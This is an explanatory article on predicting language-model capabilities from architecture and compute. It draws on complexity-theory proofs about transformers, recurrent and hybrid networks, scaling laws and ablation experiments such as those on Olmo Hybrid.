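# Forecasting which AI capabilities emerge from architectural constraints and resource allocation

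## What it means to forecast an ability from an architecture

Neural networks acquire their abilities in training, and developers mostly find out what a network can do by testing it afterwards. Forecasting from architecture means trying to predict earlier which tasks a network will learn to perform, based on its design and the data and computation its developers plan to use. Researchers do this with mathematical proofs about what a design can compute, and with measurements on small networks and across many training runs. Nearly all of this work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time.

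State tracking, the ability to work out a final situation from a sequence of ordered changes, can be tested with a short computer program. Five variables, a to e, start with the values 0 to 4. Each following line swaps some of the values, and the model has to fill in what a holds at the end. Another program tests recall, the retrieval of a particular item from earlier in the input. It lists 128 bits, each a zero or a one, and the model has to give the bit at a certain position. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of three designs on both tasks. They also added a combined task in which the variables hold positions in the list, so the network must follow the swaps and then look up a bit.

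| Task at its hardest setting | Guessing | Transformer | Recurrent network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 128 updates | about 20% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall, 128 bits | 50% | 96% | 68% | 100% |
| Combined, 128 of each | 50% | 54% | 64% | 100% |

The transformer, the design of most current language models, can look up nearly any earlier item but loses track of the swaps. The hybrid, which replaces three of the transformer's four layers with recurrent ones, can do both. What could anyone have predicted about that replacement before running the experiment?

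### Layers, attention and recurrence

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, sends these lists through a stack of layers, and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The designer sets the number of layers, and a network with four layers can carry out four rounds of computation on a token, whether the input is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

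The computation in a round depends on the kind of layer. In an attention layer, the kind that defines a transformer, each position draws directly on all the earlier positions and gives more weight to the relevant ones, which is nearly all that recall needs. Swaps are harder, because the effect of each one depends on the result of those before it. A network could apply one swap per layer, but then longer programs would need more layers. A recurrent layer reads the tokens in order and updates a fixed-size memory at each step, so it can apply swaps as they come, but long lists overflow the memory. According to Merrill and colleagues, a standard attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model holds 512 mebibytes of intermediate results for an input of 32,000 tokens, while their recurrent layer holds about one mebibyte for an input of any length.

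The pattern in the table was roughly foreseeable, and theorists had already made it more exact. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps, assuming a widely held conjecture of complexity theory. It showed the same for several popular recurrent designs, including Mamba, because they update their memory too simply. A forecast that adding a recurrent layer would help therefore had to specify which kind. The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid have a setting that lets a single update exchange two stored values (it permits negative eigenvalues in the matrix that updates the memory). With that setting off, the small hybrid's accuracy at 128 updates fell from 100% to 36%.

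The theory was less informative about the transformer's actual scores. It concerns sequences of unlimited length, yet the transformer had dropped to 28% after only eight updates, a length at which the proofs don't rule out success. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that transformers trained on swaps do learn working methods, one of which closely resembles a known parallel algorithm that merges neighbouring swaps and then merges the results. The proofs were enough to identify the right design change and the direction of its effect, but how badly the unchanged network would do also depended on training.

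### Loss and scaling laws

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what its layers compute. Developers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs. Training reduces the pretraining loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so an average loss of 1.92 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%.

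Loss falls with scale so regularly that researchers fit formulas to it, which they call scaling laws. A standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of the penalties, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. From more than 400 trained models, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.6934, A at 406.4, α at 0.3392, B at 410.7 and β at 0.2849. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later replication attempt, reported a significantly different fit, so these estimates are not reliable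 to the number of decimal places given.

We can use these constants to compare two ways of allocating a similar compute budget. The language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. The formula predicts a loss of 1.97, of which 0.05 comes from limited size and 0.22 from limited data, so Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla, with 0.09 from limited size and 0.14 from limited data. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

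Such a formula tends to become less accurate for models much larger than those it was fitted to. For the Olmo study, Merrill and colleagues fitted it to transformers of up to about a billion parameters. It predicted a loss of 2.16 for a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and the actual loss was 2.17. For one with 32 billion, it predicted 2.05, and the actual loss was 2.02. That is an error of 1.7%, but 0.03 is also about the difference in loss between their 7-billion-parameter transformer and the hybrid of the same size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the small runs and the large one grows.

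Even a perfect prediction of L would not answer the question about the swaps, because L is an average over all kinds of text and no term in the formula stands for a particular task.

### Emergent abilities

Performance on individual tasks can follow a quite different pattern from the average. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a definition the field still uses. The paper concludes that such abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the formal definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the argument depends on both.

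Arithmetic was one of their examples. On addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. The threshold for an ability therefore varies between models, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their definition and reports the main objection to it, that the jumps may come from all-or-nothing scoring.

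Forecasts matter to developers because, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, it is usually feasible to train a very large model only once. Regulators worry about having enough time to respond. CSET argues that an ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities is harder to handle if it arrives in one jump than if it grows predictably. Testing after the fact is also slow. After GPT-4's release, researchers needed almost a year to design and run trials of whether language models help with planning biological attacks. In real-money forecasting competitions, participants in 2021 dramatically underestimated the next year's results on some tasks, but those in 2022 did much better.

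### Why an ability can be missing

Forecasting when an ability will appear requires knowing what is holding it back, which is easy to misjudge. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. But Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction only, passed the test with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

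An ability is suppressed, as the term is used here, if the architecture cannot express it, if training has not found it, or if the test does not bring it out. Long sequences of swaps are the standard example of a task that a transformer cannot express. No setting of the parameters solves the task at every length, so a forecaster can say before training that more data will not help. A forecaster can also use this reasoning to find a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which rises with the task's difficulty. Since larger models tend to have more layers, the ability to solve such a task would look emergent, but its threshold would be known in advance. The forecast is only that the ability becomes possible above the threshold.

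A network can fail to learn an ability that its architecture is able to express. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on problems and answers, it got under 1% right. They then trained the same architecture on examples that included the written working, and removed that working bit by bit until only the problem and answer remained. Accuracy reached 100%, so the architecture could express multiplication all along. Under ordinary training, the network learned the outer digits of the product but got stuck on the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. A twelve-layer transformer did no better with ordinary training, though Bai and colleagues also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95%, so size may matter. A forecast of this sort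 of ability has to account for the training method as well as the architecture and budget.

A model sometimes has an ability before the usual test detects it. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through its training and tested it on MMLU in two formats. The usual format shows the model four options and asks for the right letter, while the other compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Until about 400 billion training tokens, the letter scores were no better than guessing, but the other format already showed real knowledge. Anyone who used the letter scores to forecast when the model would beat chance on MMLU would in effect have been forecasting when it would learn to answer with letters. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in small image generators, where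 direct changes to a network's internal activity produced the right new combination of size and colour well before ordinary input could. In such cases a forecaster has to predict when a given test will reveal the ability, and a better test can reveal it immediately. For example, chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, improved the mathematics of models that had finished training long before.

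### What a forecast has to specify

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) calls earlier research on warning signs "weather lore, not weather forecasting" because nobody scored the signs as predictions. Howe's experiments cover only one ability in small networks, but they show in detail what scoring requires. The ability is copying, in which the model sees a sequence recur in the text and continues it the way the text did earlier. Howe tries to forecast the training step at which each run acquires this ability.

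A forecast needs a test and a threshold on that test. Howe counts copying as present once repetition lowers the model's loss by at least 2 in two consecutive checks. An earlier threshold, half of the run's best score, failed because a single outlier late in training could change it.

A forecast also needs a time (a training step or a model size), given early enough to be useful. Across 30 runs that differed only in their random starting point (the seed), a rule based on the loss curve ranked the runs by speed exactly as well as Howe's preferred signal, an internal structure that forms before the ability does. But the loss rule typically fired only 50 steps ahead, while the internal signal fired 975 steps ahead, in runs that took 5,650 to 7,400 steps to acquire the ability.

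A forecast of a single step is nearly always wrong, so Howe gives ranges at a stated confidence and checks how often the event falls inside them, which for 90% ranges is about nine times in ten. Measuring false alarms is harder because it requires runs in which the ability never develops. Howe created some of these runs by removing all repetition from the training text, and others by using a one-layer network, which cannot form the ability. In one artificial language, the internal signal alone raised the alarm on all ten runs where copying could not develop. A company that trains one very large model has no such runs to compare it with.

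For the swaps, a forecast in this form might have been that a four-layer hybrid whose recurrent layers can exchange stored values, trained on up to 64 updates, will exceed 95% accuracy at 128 updates, and that the same hybrid with that setting off will stay below 50%. Theory supported the direction of both predictions but gave no figure for how often a training run would succeed. Merrill and colleagues reported the best of several runs for each design, so their results don't show how often runs succeeded either.

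## Proofs of what an architecture can and cannot compute

Theorists derived the limits of neural networks from their design long before language models existed. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) is the best-known example. The perceptron, an early pattern recogniser, had a single layer of adjustable weights. Each of its detectors received some of the dots in an image as input, and the perceptron output "yes" if the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs passed a threshold. Minsky and Papert worked out how many dots a detector needed as input for a perceptron to recognise a given property.

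A perceptron can compute parity, which is whether the number of black dots is odd, only if at least one of its detectors looks at all the dots. If no detector looks at more than k of the n dots, the proof starts by averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the dots. Parity doesn't depend on where the black dots are, so the averaged perceptron still computes it. Its weighted sum is now a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of black dots. As that number rises from 0 to n, the correct answer flips n times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. Its degree, and therefore k, must be at least n. Minsky and Papert also proved that detecting connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece, takes larger and larger detectors as the image grows.

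Both theorems still hold, but the book's guess that extending the study to networks with more layers would prove "sterile" was wrong. One extra layer is enough to compute parity. For n dots, the layer needs n units, where unit j switches on if at least j dots are black. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that backpropagation, still the standard way to train networks, could find suitable weights for small cases. A forecaster in 1969 could have relied on the theorems for single-layer perceptrons, but not to predict what an extra layer would do.

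### Fixed depth and state tracking

Theorists now prove theorems about networks with many layers by comparing them with circuits. A circuit is a collection of simple gates wired together without loops, with a separate circuit for each input length n. Theorists study how the number of gates and the depth (the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output) must grow with n.

*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) defines TC0 as the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates. Polynomial size means at most about n^c gates for an input of length n and some constant c. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1, so the two-layer parity network is a TC0 circuit. Multiplying long numbers and sorting are also in TC0, which fits the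 finding of Bai and colleagues that training, not the architecture, kept their small transformer from multiplying.

The gates in an NC1 circuit have at most two inputs, but the circuit's depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. This growth is slow, since the base-two logarithm is about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can replace each threshold gate. Theorists conjecture that some problems in NC1 need the growing depth and so are not in TC0.

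In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth, predicting a single token, can only solve problems in TC0. An attention layer multiplies lists of numbers, takes exponentials, adds up as many terms as there are tokens, and divides. If each number has about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens, a threshold circuit whose depth doesn't depend on n can do all of this. A network with 100 layers needs 100 such circuits stacked on top of each other, so its total depth doesn't grow with the input either. According to Merrill and colleagues, Chiang (2025) extended the result to much more precise numbers.

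Working out the result of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1. David Barrington showed in 1986 how to translate any NC1 problem into such a sequence. "True" becomes a rearrangement that moves all five objects in a cycle, and "false" becomes one that leaves them in place. For "A and B", we carry out A's rearrangement, then B's, then undo A's, then undo B's. If either is false, everything cancels out. If both are true and their cycles are suitably chosen, the result is another cycle of all five objects, which can stand for "true" in a larger formula. Each level of nesting makes the sequence four times as long, so a formula with about log n levels gives a sequence of polynomial length. The theorem uses five objects because with four or fewer, repeated nesting always ends with nothing moving.

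If a fixed-depth transformer could track five objects through every sequence of swaps, it could solve every problem in NC1, after a translation simple enough for TC0 circuits. NC1 and TC0 would then be the same class, contrary to the conjecture. Merrill and colleagues mention other tasks that are out of reach for similar reasons, including graph connectivity, the question of whether a path joins two points in a network. This problem is closely related to Minsky and Papert's connectedness.

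The theory is less informative about easier tasks. In their 2024 paper, Merrill and colleagues found that transformers and Mamba-style recurrent networks also struggled with simpler kinds of state tracking, for which it was unknown whether they could express a solution. Membership of TC0 also doesn't determine which of two designs is better at a given task. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that transformers and this family of recurrent networks cover different, overlapping parts of TC0. For example, the recurrent networks can easily remember the last bit written to a memory cell through any number of irrelevant instructions, a task on which transformers are known to fail.

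At each step, a recurrent layer multiplies its memory by a matrix and then adds something new. Whether the layer can compute anything outside TC0 depends on that matrix. In Mamba the matrix is diagonal, so it rescales each stored number separately and can't swap two of them. Alsmann and colleagues prove that a network of this kind, with a fixed number of bits per value, can't tell whether a string of identical letters has an even length. Its output must eventually stop changing as it reads the same letter repeatedly, but the correct answer changes with every letter.

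The setting that lets Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers exchange values is a factor of two. Take a memory with two values, and let k be the vector (1, −1)/√2. Merrill and colleagues compare two possible update matrices:

$$I-kk^{\top}=\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left replaces both values with their average, so the network can no longer distinguish them, while the matrix on the right swaps them. This result is about as specific as architectural theory gets, because it identifies a single coefficient that determines whether the layer can express the task.

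### Fixed memory and recall

The limit on recall is easier to prove and needs no conjecture. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, and there are 2^m different lists of m bits. If m is greater than b, at least two lists must leave the memory in the same state. When the network has to recall a bit at a position where those lists differ, it will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

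*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to stacks of recurrent layers. It proves that a single layer with the stack's combined memory can do everything the stack can, so extra layers help with recall only by adding memory. It also covers a wider family of tasks, in which one part of the input determines what the network has to look up in another. For these tasks, a purely recurrent network's total memory has to grow in proportion to the amount of text that might matter.

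Designers often save computation by restricting attention to a window of recent tokens, which limits the model's memory. Cooper and colleagues show that if an answer depends on something R tokens back, the windows of all the layers must add up to at least R. A designer can therefore tell from the specification, without training anything, that a model with ten layers and a 4,096-token window in each can't use anything more than about 41,000 tokens back.

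The counting argument is much less useful for predicting where a real recurrent network will fail. The small recurrent network in the Olmo experiments has four layers, each with four heads (units that work in parallel), and each head's memory holds at least 64 × 64 numbers. The network therefore holds at least 65,536 numbers, or 512 for every bit in a list of 128, yet its recall accuracy at that length was only 68%. Merrill and colleagues describe this result as what theory predicts, but the network had far more memory than the counting argument requires. The way the memory is organised is a likelier explanation. Each head stores items along directions in a 64-dimensional space, which has only 64 mutually perpendicular directions, so items in a longer list may interfere with each other. Training could also be the cause.

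### Combining state tracking and recall

State-based recall is the formal name for the combined task in the Olmo experiments. The input is n bits, five pointers to positions among them, and n swaps of the pointers. The network has to output the bit that the first pointer points to after the swaps. If the first pointer starts at position 3 and the third at position 8, and the only swap exchanges them, the answer is the eighth bit.

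Neither a pure transformer nor a pure recurrent network can solve the combined task at every length, because it contains both simpler tasks as special cases. If the list is all zeros except for a single 1, the answer shows whether the first pointer ends up with the position of the 1. A transformer that solved the combined task could therefore also track swaps, which is impossible at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured. Without swaps, the task becomes plain recall, and a recurrent network runs out of memory. The argument about the recurrent network does not depend on the conjecture.

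Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve the task by switching once between recurrent and attention layers, in either order. With the recurrent layers first, the network applies the swaps to the pointers, and attention then looks up the bit. For the lookup, the network assigns each position its own point on a sphere. The first pointer's final value also gives a point, and attention selects the position whose point matches it exactly. With attention first, the network looks up all five bits and then applies the swaps to the bits themselves. This order requires a more cumbersome notation for the pointers, in which 36 is written as 36 marks. It is not known whether alternating more than once lets a hybrid express anything more.

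Cooper and colleagues build hybrids on the same principle for a task called selective copying. The input mixes ordinary tokens with numbers, and the most recent number determines how far back the network must look for the token to copy. The recurrent part tracks the latest number, and attention fetches the token. The size of these hybrids grows only logarithmically with the size of the task.

Merrill and colleagues also prove a theorem about a whole class of problems, rather than a particular task. It applies to hybrids that receive padding, which means blank tokens added after the input. The blanks carry no information, but the network does some computation at each one, so adding them allows more computation. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown in 2025 that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Hybrids with a polynomial number of blanks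 can solve every problem in NC1. The proof uses Barrington's translation. The attention layers write the equivalent sequence of swaps into the blank positions, and the recurrent layers carry it out.

A padded hybrid can therefore evaluate logical formulas, such as nested combinations of "and" and "or". Transformers alone can't do this at every length if the conjecture holds, and recurrent networks alone can't because they would have to remember too much of the formula. The hybrid could need a lot of padding, since the theorem guarantees only that some fixed power of the formula's length n is enough. For a formula of 100 symbols, n² would be 10,000 blanks and n³ would be a million. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether hybrids can evaluate formulas without padding.

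### Relaxing the limits on depth

Theorists can also calculate what a network should be able to do when designers relax a limit but keep the same kinds of layer. For state tracking in a transformer, the limit is depth, because a network that applies one update per layer can apply only as many updates as it has layers.

Updating layer by layer can cause errors long before that. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a study by Lepori and co-authors that tested Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, on sentences in which a man with a fishing pole drives to "the bank". The model identifies this as a river bank, but only in its deeper layers. Its shallow layers cannot use that result when they process later words, so the model may answer as if the bank were a financial institution.

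Some tasks need fewer layers than updates. A network can merge neighbouring swaps, much as some trained transformers do, and reduce 128 swaps to a single rearrangement in seven rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can track any system with a finite number of states and can solve graph connectivity. Mozer and colleagues cite a related proof by Fagnou and co-authors (2024) that tracking entities through n changes takes log₂ n + 1 layers. By that formula, four layers cover at most eight changes, and 128 changes take eight layers.

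The practical limit for a given model depends on how many layers each round of merging takes. If a round takes one layer, a 32-layer transformer is deep enough for about four billion swaps, and the theoretical limit has no practical importance. If a round takes four layers, the same transformer is deep enough for only 256. A forecast for a real model therefore needs the number of layers per round as well as the growth rate.

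Designers can add depth without adding parameters by running the same layers several times. Mozer and colleagues point out that this only postpones the limit, because each new state still has to sit in a higher layer than the last. Removing the limit would require the network to pass results from its deep layers back to its shallow ones before reading the next token. Training would then have to process tokens in order, losing the ability to process them all at once, which is much of the transformer's appeal.

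Merrill and colleagues treat this as a general trade-off between expressivity and parallelism. If another standard conjecture holds, a network that could express everything a conventional computer can do in polynomial time would be too slow to train on long texts. Theory therefore gives some guidance on which designs companies will be able to afford, as well as on what those designs could do.

Chain of thought is another way to get more depth. Each token the model writes is fed back in at the bottom of the network, which makes every layer available again. To follow 128 swaps, the model can write out the whole arrangement after each one. Each step then involves only finding the last arrangement and the next swap, which a network of fixed depth can do.

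The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal studied this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a model can imitate any circuit with T gates in T steps, essentially by writing out the gates' values one after another. For inputs of length n, the results on depth and chain of thought are as follows.

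| Depth of the transformer | Steps written before the answer | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Grows with log n | None | State tracking with finitely many situations; graph connectivity |
| Fixed | About log n | Only slightly more than without steps |
| Fixed | About n | State tracking with finitely many situations |
| Fixed | Polynomial in n | Every problem solvable in polynomial time |

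The last three rows amount to a forecast that a short chain of thought will help little with long sequences of swaps, while one that grows in proportion to the input can make them solvable. The proofs assume that the model can find what it wrote earlier, so attention's strength in recall matters here too. They don't establish that a model will learn to write useful steps, and what deployed reasoning models do with their extra steps is a separate empirical question. Mozer and colleagues object on different grounds, calling chain of thought "a cop out" for things people do without deliberation, such as settling on the meaning of a word and sticking to it.

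### Embedding dimension and retrieval

The length of the lists of numbers inside a network also limits what it can do, for example in search. Many search systems use a network to turn each document and each query into an embedding, a list of d numbers. They score a document by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the query's embedding and adding up the products, then return the documents with the highest scores. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), Weller and colleagues asked which sets of documents such a system can return at all.

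With d = 1, every document is a point on a line, and a query can only favour one end or the other. If the system returns two documents, they will always be the two rightmost or the two leftmost, whatever the query. With d = 2 and the documents arranged around a circle, it can return any two neighbours. For 46 documents that makes 46 pairs out of a possible 1,035. More dimensions allow more combinations, and Weller and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of dimensions that a given set of queries and correct answers requires. The bound comes from the sign rank of the table that records which documents are relevant to which queries. (Sign rank is the smallest rank of any matrix with the same pattern of plus and minus signs.)

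Sign rank is hard to compute, so Weller and colleagues estimated the practical limit by experiment. They adjusted the embeddings directly, without a language model, and looked for the number of documents at which some pair could no longer be returned. They then fitted a cubic curve to the results from small cases and extrapolated. The estimated limits were about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. A real model should reach its limit sooner, because it has to compute the embeddings from text, while these estimates assume they can be set freely.

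The theorem guarantees that for any d there are some combinations no training can make retrievable. The document counts are less certain. They come from extrapolating the cubic curve well beyond the dimensions tested, and could be fairly inaccurate. When Weller and colleagues tested actual embedding models, the models had trouble with a collection of only 46 documents. About a dozen dimensions should be enough for that collection according to the fitted curve, and the models had hundreds or thousands. As with the small recurrent network and its 128 bits, the theoretical limit can't explain their difficulty.

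### From a proof to a forecast

Most of these theorems only rule out handling all lengths; a large enough network can handle any single length, if only by lookup. There are ten ways to swap two of five objects, so a network could in principle memorise the results of all 1,000 sequences of three swaps, but hardly those of the 10 billion sequences of ten. Mozer and colleagues note that some kinds of update allow a shortcut between memorising and tracking, in which the network computes the final state in one go from all the inputs. If each step flips a switch, for instance, the network only has to compute whether the number of flips is odd.

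A network can do well on shorter sequences even when a proof shows that it must fail on long enough ones. The small Olmo hybrid whose recurrent layers couldn't exchange stored values still scored 96% at 64 updates, the longest sequences it saw in training, and failed only at 128. A forecaster with only the proof could have predicted that the network would eventually fail, but not whether it would fail at 20 updates or 2,000.

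Most of the proofs about transformers and recurrent networks assume that the precision of the numbers grows slowly with the length of the input, which doesn't happen on real hardware. Alsmann and colleagues show that this assumption can change the result. A Mamba-style network with growing precision can check that a string consists of some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, but no such network with a fixed number of bits can. For such a task, the forecast depends on which model of arithmetic better describes the network at the input lengths in question.

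The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ was still unproved when Merrill and colleagues wrote about Olmo Hybrid in 2026, but complexity theory has moved fast since then. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a long-sought limit on circuits that add and multiply numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and separating TC0 from NC1 would be a result of that kind. OpenAI's new lower bound on matrix multiplication likewise applies to arithmetic circuits and has no counterpart yet for circuits that work on bits, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

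Widely used conjectures can also turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) refers to an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption behind many earlier results about which problems are hard. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, padded transformers could express swaps of five objects at every length. Transformers without padding might still lack the computation to do this, and no existing model would improve at the task. The equality would not affect the counting argument for recall.

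The most serious gap is between what a network can express and what it learns. Mozer and colleagues stress that the proof about logarithmic depth shows only that suitable weights exist. In the Olmo experiments, every architecture, including the hybrid that provably can express state-based recall, failed to learn it at one of the learning rates tried. The hybrid did learn it at a lower rate, but no one could have worked out from the theorem which rate to use.

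Proofs are therefore much better for predicting that a design won't become reliable at a task at every length than for predicting that it will. They can show that success is possible, but we need experiments to estimate how likely it is and how much training it will take.

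## Experiments that change one part of the architecture

To check a forecast about an architectural feature, researchers train two networks that differ only in that feature and compare them. Removing the feature from a working design is called an ablation. A successful comparison is better evidence for a forecasting method if the prediction was made before the result and was about a specific ability. A prediction of lower loss is useful to whoever pays for the training, but it doesn't specify what the model will be able to do.

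### One setting in the small Olmo networks

The small Olmo networks provide the cleanest test so far. Their recurrent layers have a setting that doubles one coefficient, which lets an update swap two stored values instead of averaging them. Grazzi and co-authors had argued in 2025 that recurrent layers need this setting to track state, so the experiment tested an existing prediction about a specific ability. The setting should not affect recall, because looking up a bit involves no swaps.

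Merrill and colleagues trained recurrent and hybrid networks both ways. For state tracking, they tried ten combinations of learning rate and schedule, trained for 20,000 steps, and lengthened the programs in stages from 8 updates to 64. They also inserted lines that revealed some of the current values partway through, which gave the networks more feedback than a single answer at the end would have.

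| Test | Recurrent, setting on | Recurrent, setting off | Hybrid, setting on | Hybrid, setting off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 128 updates | 100% | 22% | 100% | 36% |
| Recall, 128 bits | 68% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined, 128 of each | 64% | 57% | 100% | 57% |
| Text prediction with 1 billion parameters (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.667 |

The first three rows match the prediction. Accuracy on state tracking fell almost to chance while recall stayed almost the same, so the change can't simply have made the networks harder to train. The hybrid also lost its advantage on the combined task, which needs both abilities. The theorem about that task appeared in the same paper as the experiment, so this result is weaker evidence of successful forecasting than the state-tracking result.

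With the setting off, the recurrent network failed sooner than the hybrid. It scored 97% at 16 updates, 64% at 32 and 21% at 64, where the hybrid was still accurate. The hybrid has one fewer recurrent layer, so its attention layer presumably helps. The transformer scored only 51% after four updates, and 82% on the combined task with four swaps and four bits.

The prediction for recall was right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size. The recurrent network was perfect up to 32 bits, then dropped to 83% at 64 bits. The counting argument implied that the failure would occur at a length about a thousand times greater, or more.

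Cooper and colleagues ran a similar test on other tasks. Their proofs used small hybrids constructed by hand, which left open whether training would find them, but the experiments showed that it did. On selective copying and a version of recall with several keys, the trained hybrids matched or beat pure models with six times as many parameters. On sequences longer than those in training, the hybrids beat transformers by around ten percentage points. These predictions were also about specific abilities, and the theorems and experiments were again published together.

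### The same change in a 7-billion-parameter model

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models' training data and code, repeated the change at a much larger scale. Its transformer Olmo 3 7B and its hybrid Olmo Hybrid 7B share most of their training recipe, including about six trillion tokens of pretraining. Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 use attention limited to a window of 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces those layers with recurrent ones, and both models use full attention in the remaining quarter. The replacement therefore reduced recall much less than replacing full-attention layers would have. Merrill and colleagues also cut the hybrid's heads per layer from 32 to 30 to keep the two models about equal in size and speed.

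A forecaster could have expected from the theorems that the hybrid would be better at working out what a piece of code does, which was the motivating example. The hybrid also matched Olmo 3's accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU after 49% fewer training tokens, although the theorems did not concern such questions. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text after 35% fewer tokens. On six other benchmarks, the saving ranged from 19% to 58%.

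The code scores initially showed the opposite pattern. The table compares the two models after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage that uses more carefully selected data.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
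| MMLU Pro, a harder exam | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| LBPP, a separate coding test | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was worse than the transformer at code and scored less than half as much on LBPP. Mid-training closed the gap but gave the hybrid at most a small lead. These benchmarks test writing programs, while the theorems are about following an existing program. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against using code as the argument for hybrids than against the theorems.

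Merrill and colleagues report that their hybrid model scored 14.1 points higher than Olmo 3, a transformer, at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs. Only part of this gain comes from the architecture. When they extended both models to long inputs with the same method (YaRN), the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9, a difference of 6 points. The other 8.1 points came from using a different method (DroPE), which removes the position signals from the attention layers. They don't give a score for Olmo 3 with DroPE. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 3 points lower than the transformer. Other teams had already found that hybrids handle long inputs well, so a forecaster could have predicted the direction of the change from experience, but not its size.

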